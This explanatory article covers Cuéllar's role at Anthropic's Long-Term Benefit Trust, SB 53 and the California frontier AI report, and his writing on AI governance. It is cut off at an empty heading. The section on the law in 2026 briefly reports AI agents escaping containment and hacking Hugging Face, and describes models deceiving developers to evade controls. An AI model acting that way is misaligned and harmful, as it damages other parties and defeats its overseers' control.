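# Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

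## Who is Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and what is the Long-Term Benefit Trust?

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, known as Tino, is an American legal scholar and a former justice of the California Supreme Court. In January 2026 he became a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small body that elects most of the board of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. He resigned in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy and government relations. He was also president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a policy research institution, until July 2026.

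### Public career

Cuéllar grew up along the US–Mexico border and began his teaching career at Stanford Law School. At Stanford he also directed the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies, co-directed the Center for International Security and Cooperation, and ran the Stanford Cyber Initiative. He worked in the White House and in federal agencies in three presidential administrations, and he has sat on the President's Intelligence Advisory Board and the State Department's Foreign Affairs Policy Board. According to Anthropic, he wrote opinions on the California Supreme Court on subjects including technology and privacy, international agreements, and the separation of powers. He went from the court to Carnegie.

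Most of these posts are in law and statecraft, and only a few bear directly on AI. He began organizing classes on artificial intelligence at Stanford nearly ten years ago, and he served on a National Academy of Sciences committee on responsible computing research. With Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes, he co-led the group that wrote a 2025 report for California on frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. Still, the Trust seems to have chosen him for his experience in statecraft. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, cited AI's growing role in the competition between nations when explaining the appointment.

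When Anthropic announced the new job, Cuéllar was a professor at Stanford Law School and a senior fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. In January, Anthropic (2026) described him as chair of the board of the William & Flora Hewlett Foundation, a large grant-maker, and reported that from July he would run both the Knight-Hennessy Scholars Program and the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences at Stanford. By August, the company was referring to the Center directorship in the past tense, so he has apparently given it up. It did not mention the scholars program or the foundation, and it is unclear whether he still chairs the foundation.

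### How the Trust works

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a kind of for-profit company under Delaware law. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before it sells shares to the public, Anthropic's directors have to balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public purpose written into the charter. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for the long-term benefit of humanity.

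Even with that duty, shareholders elect the directors of a standard public benefit corporation, and they can replace a board they think is giving up too much profit for the public purpose. The Trust exists to take most of that power away from Anthropic's shareholders.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 post by Morley, Berger and Simmerman on a Harvard Law School forum, explains the Trust's original design. The three had drafted it as Anthropic's outside counsel, so their account is more reliable on what the documents contained than on whether the design would work. The Trust is a "purpose trust", which means its trustees manage it for a goal instead of for named beneficiaries. Its goal is the same as the company's.

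The Trust's power comes from a single Class T share, which gives it the right to elect and remove a set number of directors. The share carries no economic rights and no vote on general shareholder business. The Trust held 1,000 such shares until 17 September 2026, when Anthropic merged them into one, which has no expiry date, as Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

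Under the 2023 design, the Trust would elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or as Anthropic reached fundraising milestones. The board has since expanded to seven. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the Trust has had the right to elect four of the seven since February 2026, the month after Cuéllar joined.

Anthropic chose the first trustees. Since then, the trustees in office have chosen their successors by majority vote, for five places. They must consult the company's directors and chief executive and consider their views, but the trustees make the final decision. Each term lasts one year, and a trustee can serve any number of terms. Morley and colleagues said the terms are short so that the trustees have to reconsider one another often. No trustee may have a financial stake in the company. When the former Federal Reserve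 chair Ben Bernanke joined in July, Anthropic (2026) described the trustees as independent of both management and investors, with no equity in Anthropic.

Besides electing directors, the trustees advise the board and the company's leaders on how to get the most good out of advanced AI and reduce its risks. A separate agreement lets them request any information or resources reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for instance to protect confidential customer information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. The company must also tell the trustees before it takes certain major actions.

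Accounts differ on how far this amounts to a veto. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the Trust can block important decisions. As others describe the charter, it gives the trustees only advance notice, which they must act on through the directors they have elected. Anthropic also stated in its S-1 that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, a passage that Popular AI (2026) picked out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. The weaker reading looks right, and it fits Anthropic's own 2023 explanation, *The Long Term Benefit Trust*, in which the company expected the trustees to stay out of ordinary commercial decisions and focus on extreme events. Its example was making sure that the company's leaders have reason to test future models carefully for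 catastrophic risks when they might otherwise put being first to market above everything.

### Counting votes on the board

If the trustees act mainly through directors, then the number of directors matters a great deal. A writer who posts under the name loops worked through the charter as it stood shortly before the company went public. On 7 October 2026, by the account that loops (2026) gave in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the seven seats divided like this:

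- **The Trust elected four.** Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, occupied three of them. The fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. (Liddell's place on this list is an inference by elimination.)
- **Common shareholders elected two:** Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, its president.
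- **Holders of voting preferred stock elected one**, Yasmin Razavi. Preferred stock is the kind that investors in private companies usually buy.

When every seat is filled, the Trust's directors outnumber the others four to three. If they vote together, they can pass any motion that needs a simple majority and defeat any motion from the other three.

With one of the Trust's seats empty, the Trust has elected three of the six directors. The charter let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. Dario Amodei, who is one of the three directors the Trust did not elect, would therefore decide a tied vote. To pass something against his wishes, the Trust's directors would have to win over Daniela Amodei or Razavi for a four-to-two majority. The conflict rule would probably stop him from using the casting vote to save his own job, but on a question such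 as whether to release a model, the empty seat gave him the final say that the Trust's directors would otherwise have had.

The trustees could end this at any time by filling the seat, and loops urged them to. They had not been quick to do so. Narasimhan joined the board on 14 April 2026 and Kreps left in May, so the Trust had all four of its directors in place for at most seven weeks between February and early October.

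All of this assumes that the Trust's directors vote together, which they may not. Trustees elect directors and can remove them, but they do not cast directors' votes, and each director must use their own judgment to balance profit, the interests of affected people and public purpose. A four-to-three majority gives the Trust less influence if one of the four tends to agree with management, and an empty seat reduces that influence less if Razavi tends to agree with the trustees.

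### Who can change the Trust

For three years outsiders could not read the agreement that governs the Trust. The Wall Street Journal's article, which Bilanz published on 22 October 2026, still described its terms as undisclosed, and loops had called on Anthropic two weeks earlier to publish the agreement. Anthropic published it on 26 October as Exhibit 99.1, one of 33 exhibits that came with the S-1, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

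Morley and colleagues outlined the amendment rules in 2023. The trustees could change the Trust by agreement with the stockholders. They could do the same with the company's directors, but only until the Trust gained the right to elect a board majority, so that option would have closed in February 2026. A supermajority of stockholders could also change the Trust without the trustees' consent, which the lawyers called a kind of failsafe against the trustees. The required supermajority grows over time, on the theory that the commitment should strengthen as the technology becomes more powerful.

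This rule will trouble anyone who sees the Trust as a check on commercial pressure, because it lets the people with the most money at stake rewrite the body that is supposed to restrain them. But it is not obvious what should replace it, since five trustees who choose their own successors and have no owner above them would otherwise answer to hardly anyone. The agreement does allow the company, and groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, to sue to enforce the Trust's terms. But a lawsuit would not help if the agreement itself were badly designed, because it can only hold trustees to those terms.

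In early October, loops found nothing in the certificate of incorporation that would let other shareholders overrule the Trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the Trust's own consent, so any override had to be in the trust agreement. Three weeks later, after reading the S-1, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E stock, which has no economic value and carries votes only on certain limited matters. If Mowshowitz is right, insiders can override the Trust without a supermajority of outside investors. This would protect well against a takeover by shareholders who care only about returns, but much less well in a dispute between the trustees and the founders and staff.

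### After the share listing

Anthropic's shares now trade on the Nasdaq. Anthropic (2026) priced the shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, with trading to begin the next day, and announced on 20 November that the sale had closed (Anthropic, 2026).

The listing changed how three of the board's seats are filled and left the Trust's four alone. Common and preferred shareholders used to elect directors separately. They now fill all three seats in one general vote, and a new Class F share carries 50.1 percent of that vote. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds the share. If most of them cannot agree on how to use it, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. Holders of Class A stock, the kind sold to the public, share the remaining 49.9 percent. Amazon and Google own large stakes, but mainly in non-voting stock. The Trust and the founders can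 therefore choose the whole board between them.

This removes pressure on the trustees from outside investors, who can no longer put a director of their own on the board, but strengthens pressure from the founders, who can put three directors on it. If the new charter keeps the chief executive's casting vote, an empty Trust seat matters as much as it did in October.

Because the Trust controls the board, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and need not have an independent committee for nominating directors, as Reuters explained in *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), carried by KSL. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on that committee. The committee also receives advance notice of each new trustee's appointment, so she learns of the choice before it takes effect. The board's safety and risk committee, by contrast, consisted in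 October of Narasimhan and Liddell, both of them the Trust's directors.

Over time, power shifts from the founders to the Trust. The founders' Class F share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at the company, while the Trust's Class T share has no such limit. The board would then split into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from that point, but he doubts that it is the right body to oversee AI safety because he sees it as a group suited to good governance in general. Its present members are Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Bernanke, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs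 to the trust* that the vacancy remaining after Stubbs's appointment was the one Cuéllar had left in August. The trustees had still not filled it when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November.

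## What did the California report he co-led recommend, and what became law?

Before joining the Trust, Cuéllar co-led the 2025 report on which California modeled much of SB 53, its law on frontier AI. SB 53 was the first state statute specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Legislators adopted most of the report's recommendations on disclosure by AI companies, but far fewer of its recommendations on having outsiders check those disclosures.

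### The veto of SB 1047

The report grew out of SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that the California legislature passed in 2024 but that did not become law. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used at least 10^26 computing operations. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53* (2025), developers would have had to keep the ability to shut a dangerous model down, hire an outside auditor, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a model caused death, injury or damage, the fine could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30 percent for a repeat offense.

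Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size, although smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading. Senator Scott Wiener replied that AI companies' voluntary commitments were unenforceable, and he denied that his bill lacked evidence.

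That same month Newsom asked Cuéllar, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley for a report on how California should govern generative AI. He mentioned the work with Li when he announced his veto of SB 1047, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Li, one of the three co-leads, had already publicly criticized the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

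The group released a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 18 March 2025 and the final version on 17 June (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report lists 23 contributors, with Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie as lead writers, so not every line necessarily reflects Cuéllar's own view. It endorses no particular bill and leaves out AI's effects on work, the environmental impact of data centers, and many of the specific ways people can misuse AI.

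### Evidence before the harm

The central argument starts from an "evidence dilemma", a term from an international AI safety report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. If a government acts early, on thin evidence, its rules may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if it waits for proof, it may be too late to prevent the harm, especially if AI capabilities jump suddenly.

Bommasani and colleagues argued that policymakers should consider evidence beyond harms that have already happened, including modeling, simulation, deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave, and comparisons with earlier technologies. They pointed out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous harm. They based most of their argument on three historical cases.

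The internet's early engineers designed it for a small community whose members trusted one another. Researchers were warning about computer security in the 1970s, and in 1988 a graduate student released a self-copying program, the Morris worm, that compromised 5 to 10 percent of all connected machines within a day. Policymakers dealt with incidents one at a time, and by the time the internet was commercial, its insecure design was very hard to change.

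In the tobacco case, the manufacturers' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they paid for public statements that stressed doubt. The first regulation, in 1966, required a mild one-line warning on each pack. Lawsuits eventually revealed what the companies knew and led to a 1998 settlement, with payments estimated at $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

Energy companies had forecasts of global warming when its harms had barely begun. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute described a 25 percent rise in carbon dioxide by 2000 as realistic, and ExxonMobil's researchers later modeled future warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy. In public, ExxonMobil described such projections as uncertain or speculative.

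The working group drew its "trust but verify" approach from these cases. Developers know more about their models than anyone else, so the government should use their expertise. But they have commercial reasons to play down what they find, so someone independent must be able to check their findings.

The group qualified the comparison. It did not claim that AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies, and it acknowledged that many AI companies already publish safety frameworks. It also conceded that a state can regulate pesticides, buildings or seat belts within its borders more easily than software, and that individuals cannot opt out of AI's effects on society as they can avoid some other risks.

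The warnings proved right in all three cases, so the cases show the harm of ignoring a correct forecast but do little to help a legislator tell a correct forecast from a false alarm. They are a better argument for disclosure and reporting rules, which impose a relatively small burden if the alarm is false, than for strict limits on development.

### Four ways to get more evidence

**Public disclosure.** The group wanted more public information about how developers obtain training data, manage risks, protect their models from theft and test them before release, and about how people use the models afterwards. It relied on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they made public. They averaged 47 percent for information about risks, 31 percent for information about reducing those risks, and 15 percent for information about their models' downstream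 impact (where people use the models and to what effect). These scores predate SB 53.

**Third-party evaluation.** Some scholars worry about "transparency washing", in which companies disclose more and nothing else changes. Bommasani and colleagues accepted that disclosure alone does not make anyone accountable, and a company can disclose only what it knows. Outside evaluators are more numerous and varied than a company's own testers, and they do not depend on its money. But developers' terms of service often prohibit such research, so someone who finds a flaw may be banned or sued. The group favored a legal safe harbor for good-faith researchers, similar to the protection cybersecurity testers have. More than 350 AI researchers and advocates had called for one in March 2024.

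**Whistleblower protection.** Existing laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts. A company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law, so an employee who reports it could be unprotected. The group suggested that lawmakers consider also covering good-faith reports of risk. It raised but did not settle whether to cover contractors, since wider coverage brings more accountability but also higher costs.

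The group proposed an adverse event reporting system for AI, like those regulators already use for aircraft incidents and illness after vaccination. Developers would have to report harms, and users could do so voluntarily. The group advised starting with a short, precise list of harms, because broad criteria in other fields have buried useful reports among useless ones. Agencies would then revise the list as they learned from the reports. But in existing systems, companies and doctors often fail to report even when the law requires it, and agencies need staff to read the reports they receive.

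### Deciding whom the rules cover

Each of these duties needs a threshold, and the group compared four kinds:

- **Developer thresholds** use the size of the company, such as its revenue or number of employees. They suit a rule that is meant to spare startups.
- **Cost thresholds** use the resources that went into a model, usually the computing power for training. Governments often use this as a stand-in for capability or risk.
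- **Model thresholds** use what a model can do in tests, such as finding software vulnerabilities. They suit a rule against misuse.
- **Impact thresholds** use how widely people rely on a model. They suit a rule about large-scale disruption.

The group said the choice of threshold should depend on a rule's purpose, because a threshold that measures the wrong thing will cover the wrong companies. A headcount threshold, for example, could exempt a small company with a dangerous model and cover a large manufacturer that is only experimenting with AI.

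A developer can estimate its computing needs before training starts, but it learns a model's test results only after training and its number of users only after release. A threshold based on the number of users therefore cannot easily trigger a duty about how to gather training data. It also helps if outsiders can check the measurement. Under an earlier AI rule in New York, companies decided for themselves whether they were covered, which led to widespread "null compliance," where a company published nothing and outsiders could not tell whether it was breaking the rule or fell outside it.

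Bommasani and colleagues concluded that generic measures of company size were generally undesirable, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model. They advised against using training compute alone, though they thought it could work as an easy first filter. They also recommended that the state be able to change both the measure it chose and its numerical cutoff.

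More than 60 people and organizations commented on the draft. Some said AI companies had been far more cooperative than tobacco and oil companies. Others wanted precise definitions of "harm" and "incident", doubted that there were enough competent evaluators, or questioned whether California had the expertise to regulate AI. Commenters also disagreed about compute thresholds, which some called necessary and others wanted rejected more firmly.

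In the final version, the group criticized compute thresholds more strongly, put more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition of adverse events, and added material on whistleblowers who are not employees. It kept the historical cases and said it still disagreed with many of the critics. It did not supply the detailed definitions, leaving the legislature to decide what would count as an incident.

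### What survived in SB 53

On 9 July 2025 Wiener drew on the final report to add transparency duties for the largest AI companies to SB 53, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The table compares the working group's recommendations with the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

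| Recommendation | SB 53 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose safety, security and testing practices | Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize their risk assessments when they release a model | Adopted |
| Disclose data sources and downstream impact | No such duty, though a separate 2024 law covers training data | Left out |
| Use third-party evaluation | Large developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but need not hire any | Weakened |
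| Protect independent researchers | No safe harbor | Left out |
| Protect whistleblowers who report risks, perhaps including contractors | Protects employees whose job involves critical safety risks, even if they report no illegal act, but not contractors | Partly adopted |
| Require incident reports from developers and accept them from users | Does both, but defines incidents very narrowly | Adopted |
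| Fit thresholds to their purpose and keep them easy to change | Uses training compute, plus revenue for the heavier duties, and leaves changes to the legislature | Weakened |

The bill had followed the report more closely during the summer. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added annual third-party audits, starting in 2030, to carry out the working group's recommendation. By the committee's September hearing, legislators had removed the audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and taken away the attorney general's power to adjust who is covered.

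One of the report's principles lists whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key instruments for transparency. Legislators copied that sentence almost word for word into the law's findings but left out third-party evaluations.

The law still bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek a fine from a large developer that breaks its own framework. But each company writes its own framework, and the law doesn't require an independent evaluator to examine the evidence behind it.

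The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted the report against SB 53, arguing that a revenue threshold would miss small developers with dangerous models. The report does warn against thresholds of that kind. SB 53 partly addresses this problem by applying basic disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower rules to every developer above the compute threshold, whatever its revenue. The same groups also called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error.

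*California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lawmakers had weakened the bill after industry lobbying. In December, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticized late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection. "Illusion" is perhaps too strong, because other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law to report violations of SB 53. But the new protections don't cover someone outside the safety staff who sees a serious danger that breaks no law.

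Anthropic supported the bill. In a letter that the Assembly committee reproduced, the company wrote that SB 53 put "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure, without the prescriptive technical rules of SB 1047. It said the bill would formalize what Anthropic and several competitors already did, and would stop rivals from gaining an advantage by disclosing less. That is a reasonable case for the law, but Anthropic was also endorsing duties that would require little change from it. Disclosure mainly serves the "trust" half of "trust but verify", and Anthropic did not address the missing audits in its letter.

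### What happens after a serious incident

Suppose that a developer had revenue of $2 billion last year and trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Both figures are above the thresholds, so it is a "large frontier developer". Its staff then lose control of the model, and someone is injured as a result. Under SB 53 this is a critical safety incident, and the developer has to do the following:

1. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering this.
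2. Within 15 days of discovering the incident, it must report to California's Office of Emergency Services. The report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The company can amend the report later.

Each report is exempt from public records requests. From 2027, the office will publish only anonymized totals each year, but it can share individual reports with the governor, the legislature or other agencies.

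If the company fails to report, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, or 0.05 percent of the company's annual revenue, as a penalty for not reporting rather than for the injury itself. A developer with revenue of $500 million or less has the same duty to report, but the law's penalty section names only large developers.

### The law in 2026

In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 defines an incident narrowly, and the state said that this one fell below the law's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Wiener said Newsom should have signed the original bill.

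The statute helps explain the state's answer. An autonomous cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Most kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and the state evidently did not think this applied. Earlier drafts required less actual harm for some kinds of incident, so one of those drafts might have covered the hack.

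The working group had itself recommended a narrow start, but legislators left out the means of widening the definition of an incident. The law requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not to review what counts as an incident.

In November, in *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026) defended SB 53 as a first step and wrote that California would need stronger arrangements for evaluating models and would have to make sure the government received enough information about serious incidents. Singer was again the lead writer, and Cuéllar was a co-author. Cuéllar did his work on the paper at Carnegie before he joined Anthropic, which the law covers.

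California has begun to revisit the measures it cut. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register from 2029, but neither law requires developers to be audited (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up that work and draft recommendations on mandatory independent verification, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator have since introduced a bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

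AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois now have their own frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The federal government may still limit such laws. According to Moses, a Justice Department task force on AI litigation is targeting state laws, including California's, and SB 53 itself does not apply where federal law preempts it.

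## What has Cuéllar argued about how AI should be governed?

Cuéllar has written about AI and government for ten years, first as a justice of the California Supreme Court, then as Carnegie's president, and since August 2026 as an Anthropic executive. He has repeatedly argued that anyone who relies on AI for an important decision should be able to give reasons that other people can examine and dispute. His views have shifted more on how much of government people can leave to software.

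### Courts as a backstop

Cuéllar gave the keynote at a Columbia Law Review symposium on 5 April 2019, while he was a justice. According to Columbia University's *Columbia Law Review Symposium 2019* (2019), the organizers thought courts had to lead on AI because the United States had so little legislation on it. In *A Common Law for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Cuéllar (2019) argued that the country already regulated AI through the common law, the rules judges build up by deciding one dispute after another.

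Tort law covers the care people owe one another, contract law covers their bargains, and property law covers what they own. All three apply to a new technology as soon as people start using it, even if no legislature has addressed it. Judges had already adapted old rules to email. In 2003 the California Supreme Court declined to find that a former Intel employee's mass emails to the company's staff were a trespass on its property. Cuéllar thought that even well-informed people overlooked this kind of regulation and assumed the market had no rules until a legislature wrote some.

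Ideas such as "reasonable care" and "foreseeable harm" are loose enough to fit new facts, but a judge can apply them only after learning how a decision came about. Cuéllar therefore proposed a standard he called "relational non-arbitrariness", which comes down to three questions:

1. Is there some basis on which a person could defend the decision as non-arbitrary?
2. Did the AI system convey to its user some of the complexity of the analysis and the values in conflict?
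3. Can people who took part in the decision, or whom it affects, go on to discuss it?

He doubted that courts were meeting this standard. In *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin judge had used an algorithm's risk assessment in sentencing, although neither the judge nor the defendant could see its methodology. The state's supreme court found no violation of due process and asked only that such assessments carry a written warning. Cuéllar thought it far from clear that the warning would let anyone discuss the algorithm's design or data.

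In the published lecture, Cuéllar thanked several people for conversations, including Fei-Fei Li, who later co-led the California report with him, and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI.

### From one crash to a rule

Cuéllar began the lecture with two cars on a California freeway. The driver of the older car sees in his mirror that the newer car behind him seems to be driving itself, while the person in its driver's seat texts and glances out of the side window. He starts to experiment by braking gently, and the newer car does the same. If he drifts slightly off the center of his lane, its autopilot seems to switch off, and the person behind has to take the wheel.

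Nobody gets hurt in his story. But suppose the newer car swerves at that moment and injures a motorcyclist, who sues both the person in the driver's seat and the manufacturer. On Cuéllar's approach, a court might reason as follows:

1. **Duty.** The court decides whether the manufacturer owed the motorcyclist a duty of care. A 1958 California case that Cuéllar cited, *Biakanja v. Irving*, tells judges to consider moral blame and the prevention of future harm, among other factors.
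2. **Reasonable reliance.** The court asks whether a reasonable person would have texted while the autopilot drove. The answer depends partly on the system's official limits and on what the manufacturer told buyers.
3. **Foreseeability and cause.** The court asks whether the manufacturer could have foreseen that a small drift by the car in front would switch the autopilot off. For this it needs the car's records and someone who can explain them.
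4. **Ruling.** Suppose the records reveal half a second's warning, and the company's own tests had already exposed the problem. The court holds the company liable for handing back control too abruptly.

In the next case, perhaps the car gave ten seconds' warning and the driver was asleep, so the court blames the driver. Several such rulings give manufacturers a rough rule about warnings without any legislation, and judges can adjust that rule as cars and drivers change.

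Cuéllar suggested rewarding companies whose AI systems justify their decisions in terms that auditors can check. A court might presume that such a company took its duties seriously unless the other side proved otherwise. He also wanted judges to consider effects beyond the case before them, because relying on AI can be sensible for one person but harmful if everyone does it and human skills fade. A trucking company that kept its drivers' hands on the wheel might therefore be acting reasonably even if all its rivals had automated.

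The third step is the hardest with modern AI. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey write that the "black-box" problem, the inability to find out what an AI did in a given instance, has stumped some tort scholars, though the paper offers its own framework for handling it. Cuéllar recognized the difficulty. His three questions help a judge identify a good explanation, but they don't provide a way to get one from a neural network.

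Timing is a more serious problem, because a court usually has to wait until someone is hurt and sues. A few car crashes might lead to a good rule without more harm than society can bear, but after a catastrophe there might be no second case in which to improve the rule. AI also changes quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) warned that AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses" in the several years Congress can take to act. He was writing about legislation, but case law is also slow, since it needs a series of lawsuits and each can take years.

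Cuéllar accepted that agencies might sometimes need to regulate AI, and the California report later argued for acting on evidence before harm occurs. At the same symposium, Pasquale (2019), in *Data-Informed Duties in AI Development*, wanted judges and regulators to start defining responsibilities while the technology was young. But Cuéllar opposed displacing tort law in the name of innovation while judges were still learning how to apply it to AI. His position seems right so far, since Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, finds advance regulation of foundation models so weak that tort law will largely govern frontier AI for now.

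### Software inside government

Cuéllar was already a justice in December 2016, a little over two years before the lecture, when he wrote *Preparing for Cyberdelegation and Its Risks* for The Regulatory Review. The essay asked what happens when the government itself relies on AI, which he called "cyberdelegation." He expected this to make agencies' decisions more consistent but also to cause four kinds of trouble.

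Officials have to tell a program what to maximize, and people who agree on a broad goal often disagree on the details. A program that helped impose economic sanctions would be making political trade-offs that no one had debated. Some human quirks may also be worth keeping. For example, giving one person's story more weight than a statistic may be part of empathy, even though it looks like a bias. An environmental agency that collected data everywhere to catch polluters might reduce pollution but also give hackers a way into industrial plants. A program that assigned food inspectors might be unable to give importers a reasoned explanation of its choices. Cuéllar warned that reliance on such programs would be hard to reverse, because an agency that has let its own expertise erode has great difficulty rebuilding it.

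The next day, in *Deciding Whether Software Will Eat the Bureaucracy*, Cuéllar (2016) proposed remedies. American courts generally presume that officials reached their decisions properly, and do not inquire how. Cuéllar suggested relaxing that presumption so that particular officials would have to answer for relying on tools they might not fully understand. He also wanted courts to compare an agency's stated reasons with its actual method. For example, if an agency claims to freeze the assets of groups above a fixed level of suspicion, it should not use an algorithm that keeps redefining that level.

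By 2022, as Carnegie's president, he was more hopeful. With Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, he considered laws with a built-in learning algorithm. A limit on factory emissions, for instance, could adjust itself as companies and their customers changed their behavior. To train many such algorithms, someone has to write a cost function, a formula that penalizes errors. In *Artificially Intelligent Regulation*, Cuéllar and Huq (2022) saw this as an advantage because it would force the government to be explicit about its goals and trade-offs. It would also give less discretion to regulators who might be too close to an industry.

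In 2016 Cuéllar feared that software would hide political choices, but in 2022 he hoped it would expose them. Which happens depends on whether the public can see and understand the formula. Cuéllar and Huq acknowledged that designers' biases could enter the law unseen by the people it governs, and that a self-updating law might prolong the power of a majority that voters had since removed. Their proposal is also hard to reconcile with his 2019 standard. If nobody can explain why the emissions limit moved, a factory owner fined for exceeding it cannot dispute the reasons for the change. They suggested that legislators could demand transparency suited to practical reasoning, which is the right demand but hard to meet with a system that keeps learning.

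### Democratic control

In another 2022 essay, *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Cuéllar and Huq argued that democracies should treat AI mainly as a matter of policy instead of asking first whether it violates someone's rights. One of their examples is software that predicts who will succeed as a teacher. If its designers try hard to avoid bad hires, it will turn away more people who would have taught well. That choice affects who gets a job, even if it violates nobody's rights. They wanted regulators to examine the whole "AI system", meaning the software and the institution that uses it, because much depends on who receives the output and whether anyone can overrule it.

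They expected companies to regulate themselves if democracies did not, as Facebook had with the board they called its "Supreme Court". They respected some of that board's members but questioned whether private rules that take the place of public law are legitimate. The same doubt would apply to the Trust if anyone cited it as a reason not to legislate.

A deeper problem than weak institutions is that AI can shape what voters want. If a news feed forms people's political opinions, their votes are no longer an independent check on the feed. Cuéllar and Huq took this seriously but did not think it made democratic regulation hopeless. They argued, largely on practical grounds, that democracies muddle through and that the critics they discussed had offered few detailed alternatives.

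In 2025 Cuéllar and the philosopher Seth Lazar wrote about AI agents, systems that carry out long series of actions toward a goal. Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) argued that if democratic states support open and decentralized access to frontier models, agents could guide people through complicated choices, detect manipulation, and help citizens organize against overreach by companies or governments. They added that citizens would still have to set the agenda, form a common will and make the final decisions, since much of democracy's value lies in taking part. They also worried that agents could give a leader a bureaucracy that never refuses orders, whereas the officials who carry out a president's orders today may refuse.

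A month earlier, Farrell and Han (2025) had complained in *AI and Democratic Publics* that research on using AI to improve democracy often rests on unstated assumptions about how democracy works. This criticism applies less to Lazar and Cuéllar, who state their assumptions. A more serious concern is who would supply citizens with these agents. If a few large companies do, an agent meant to protect its user from corporate power may end up serving the company that made it. Lazar and Cuéllar conceded that a competitive market was unlikely to last long without deliberate support.

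### Who gains from AI

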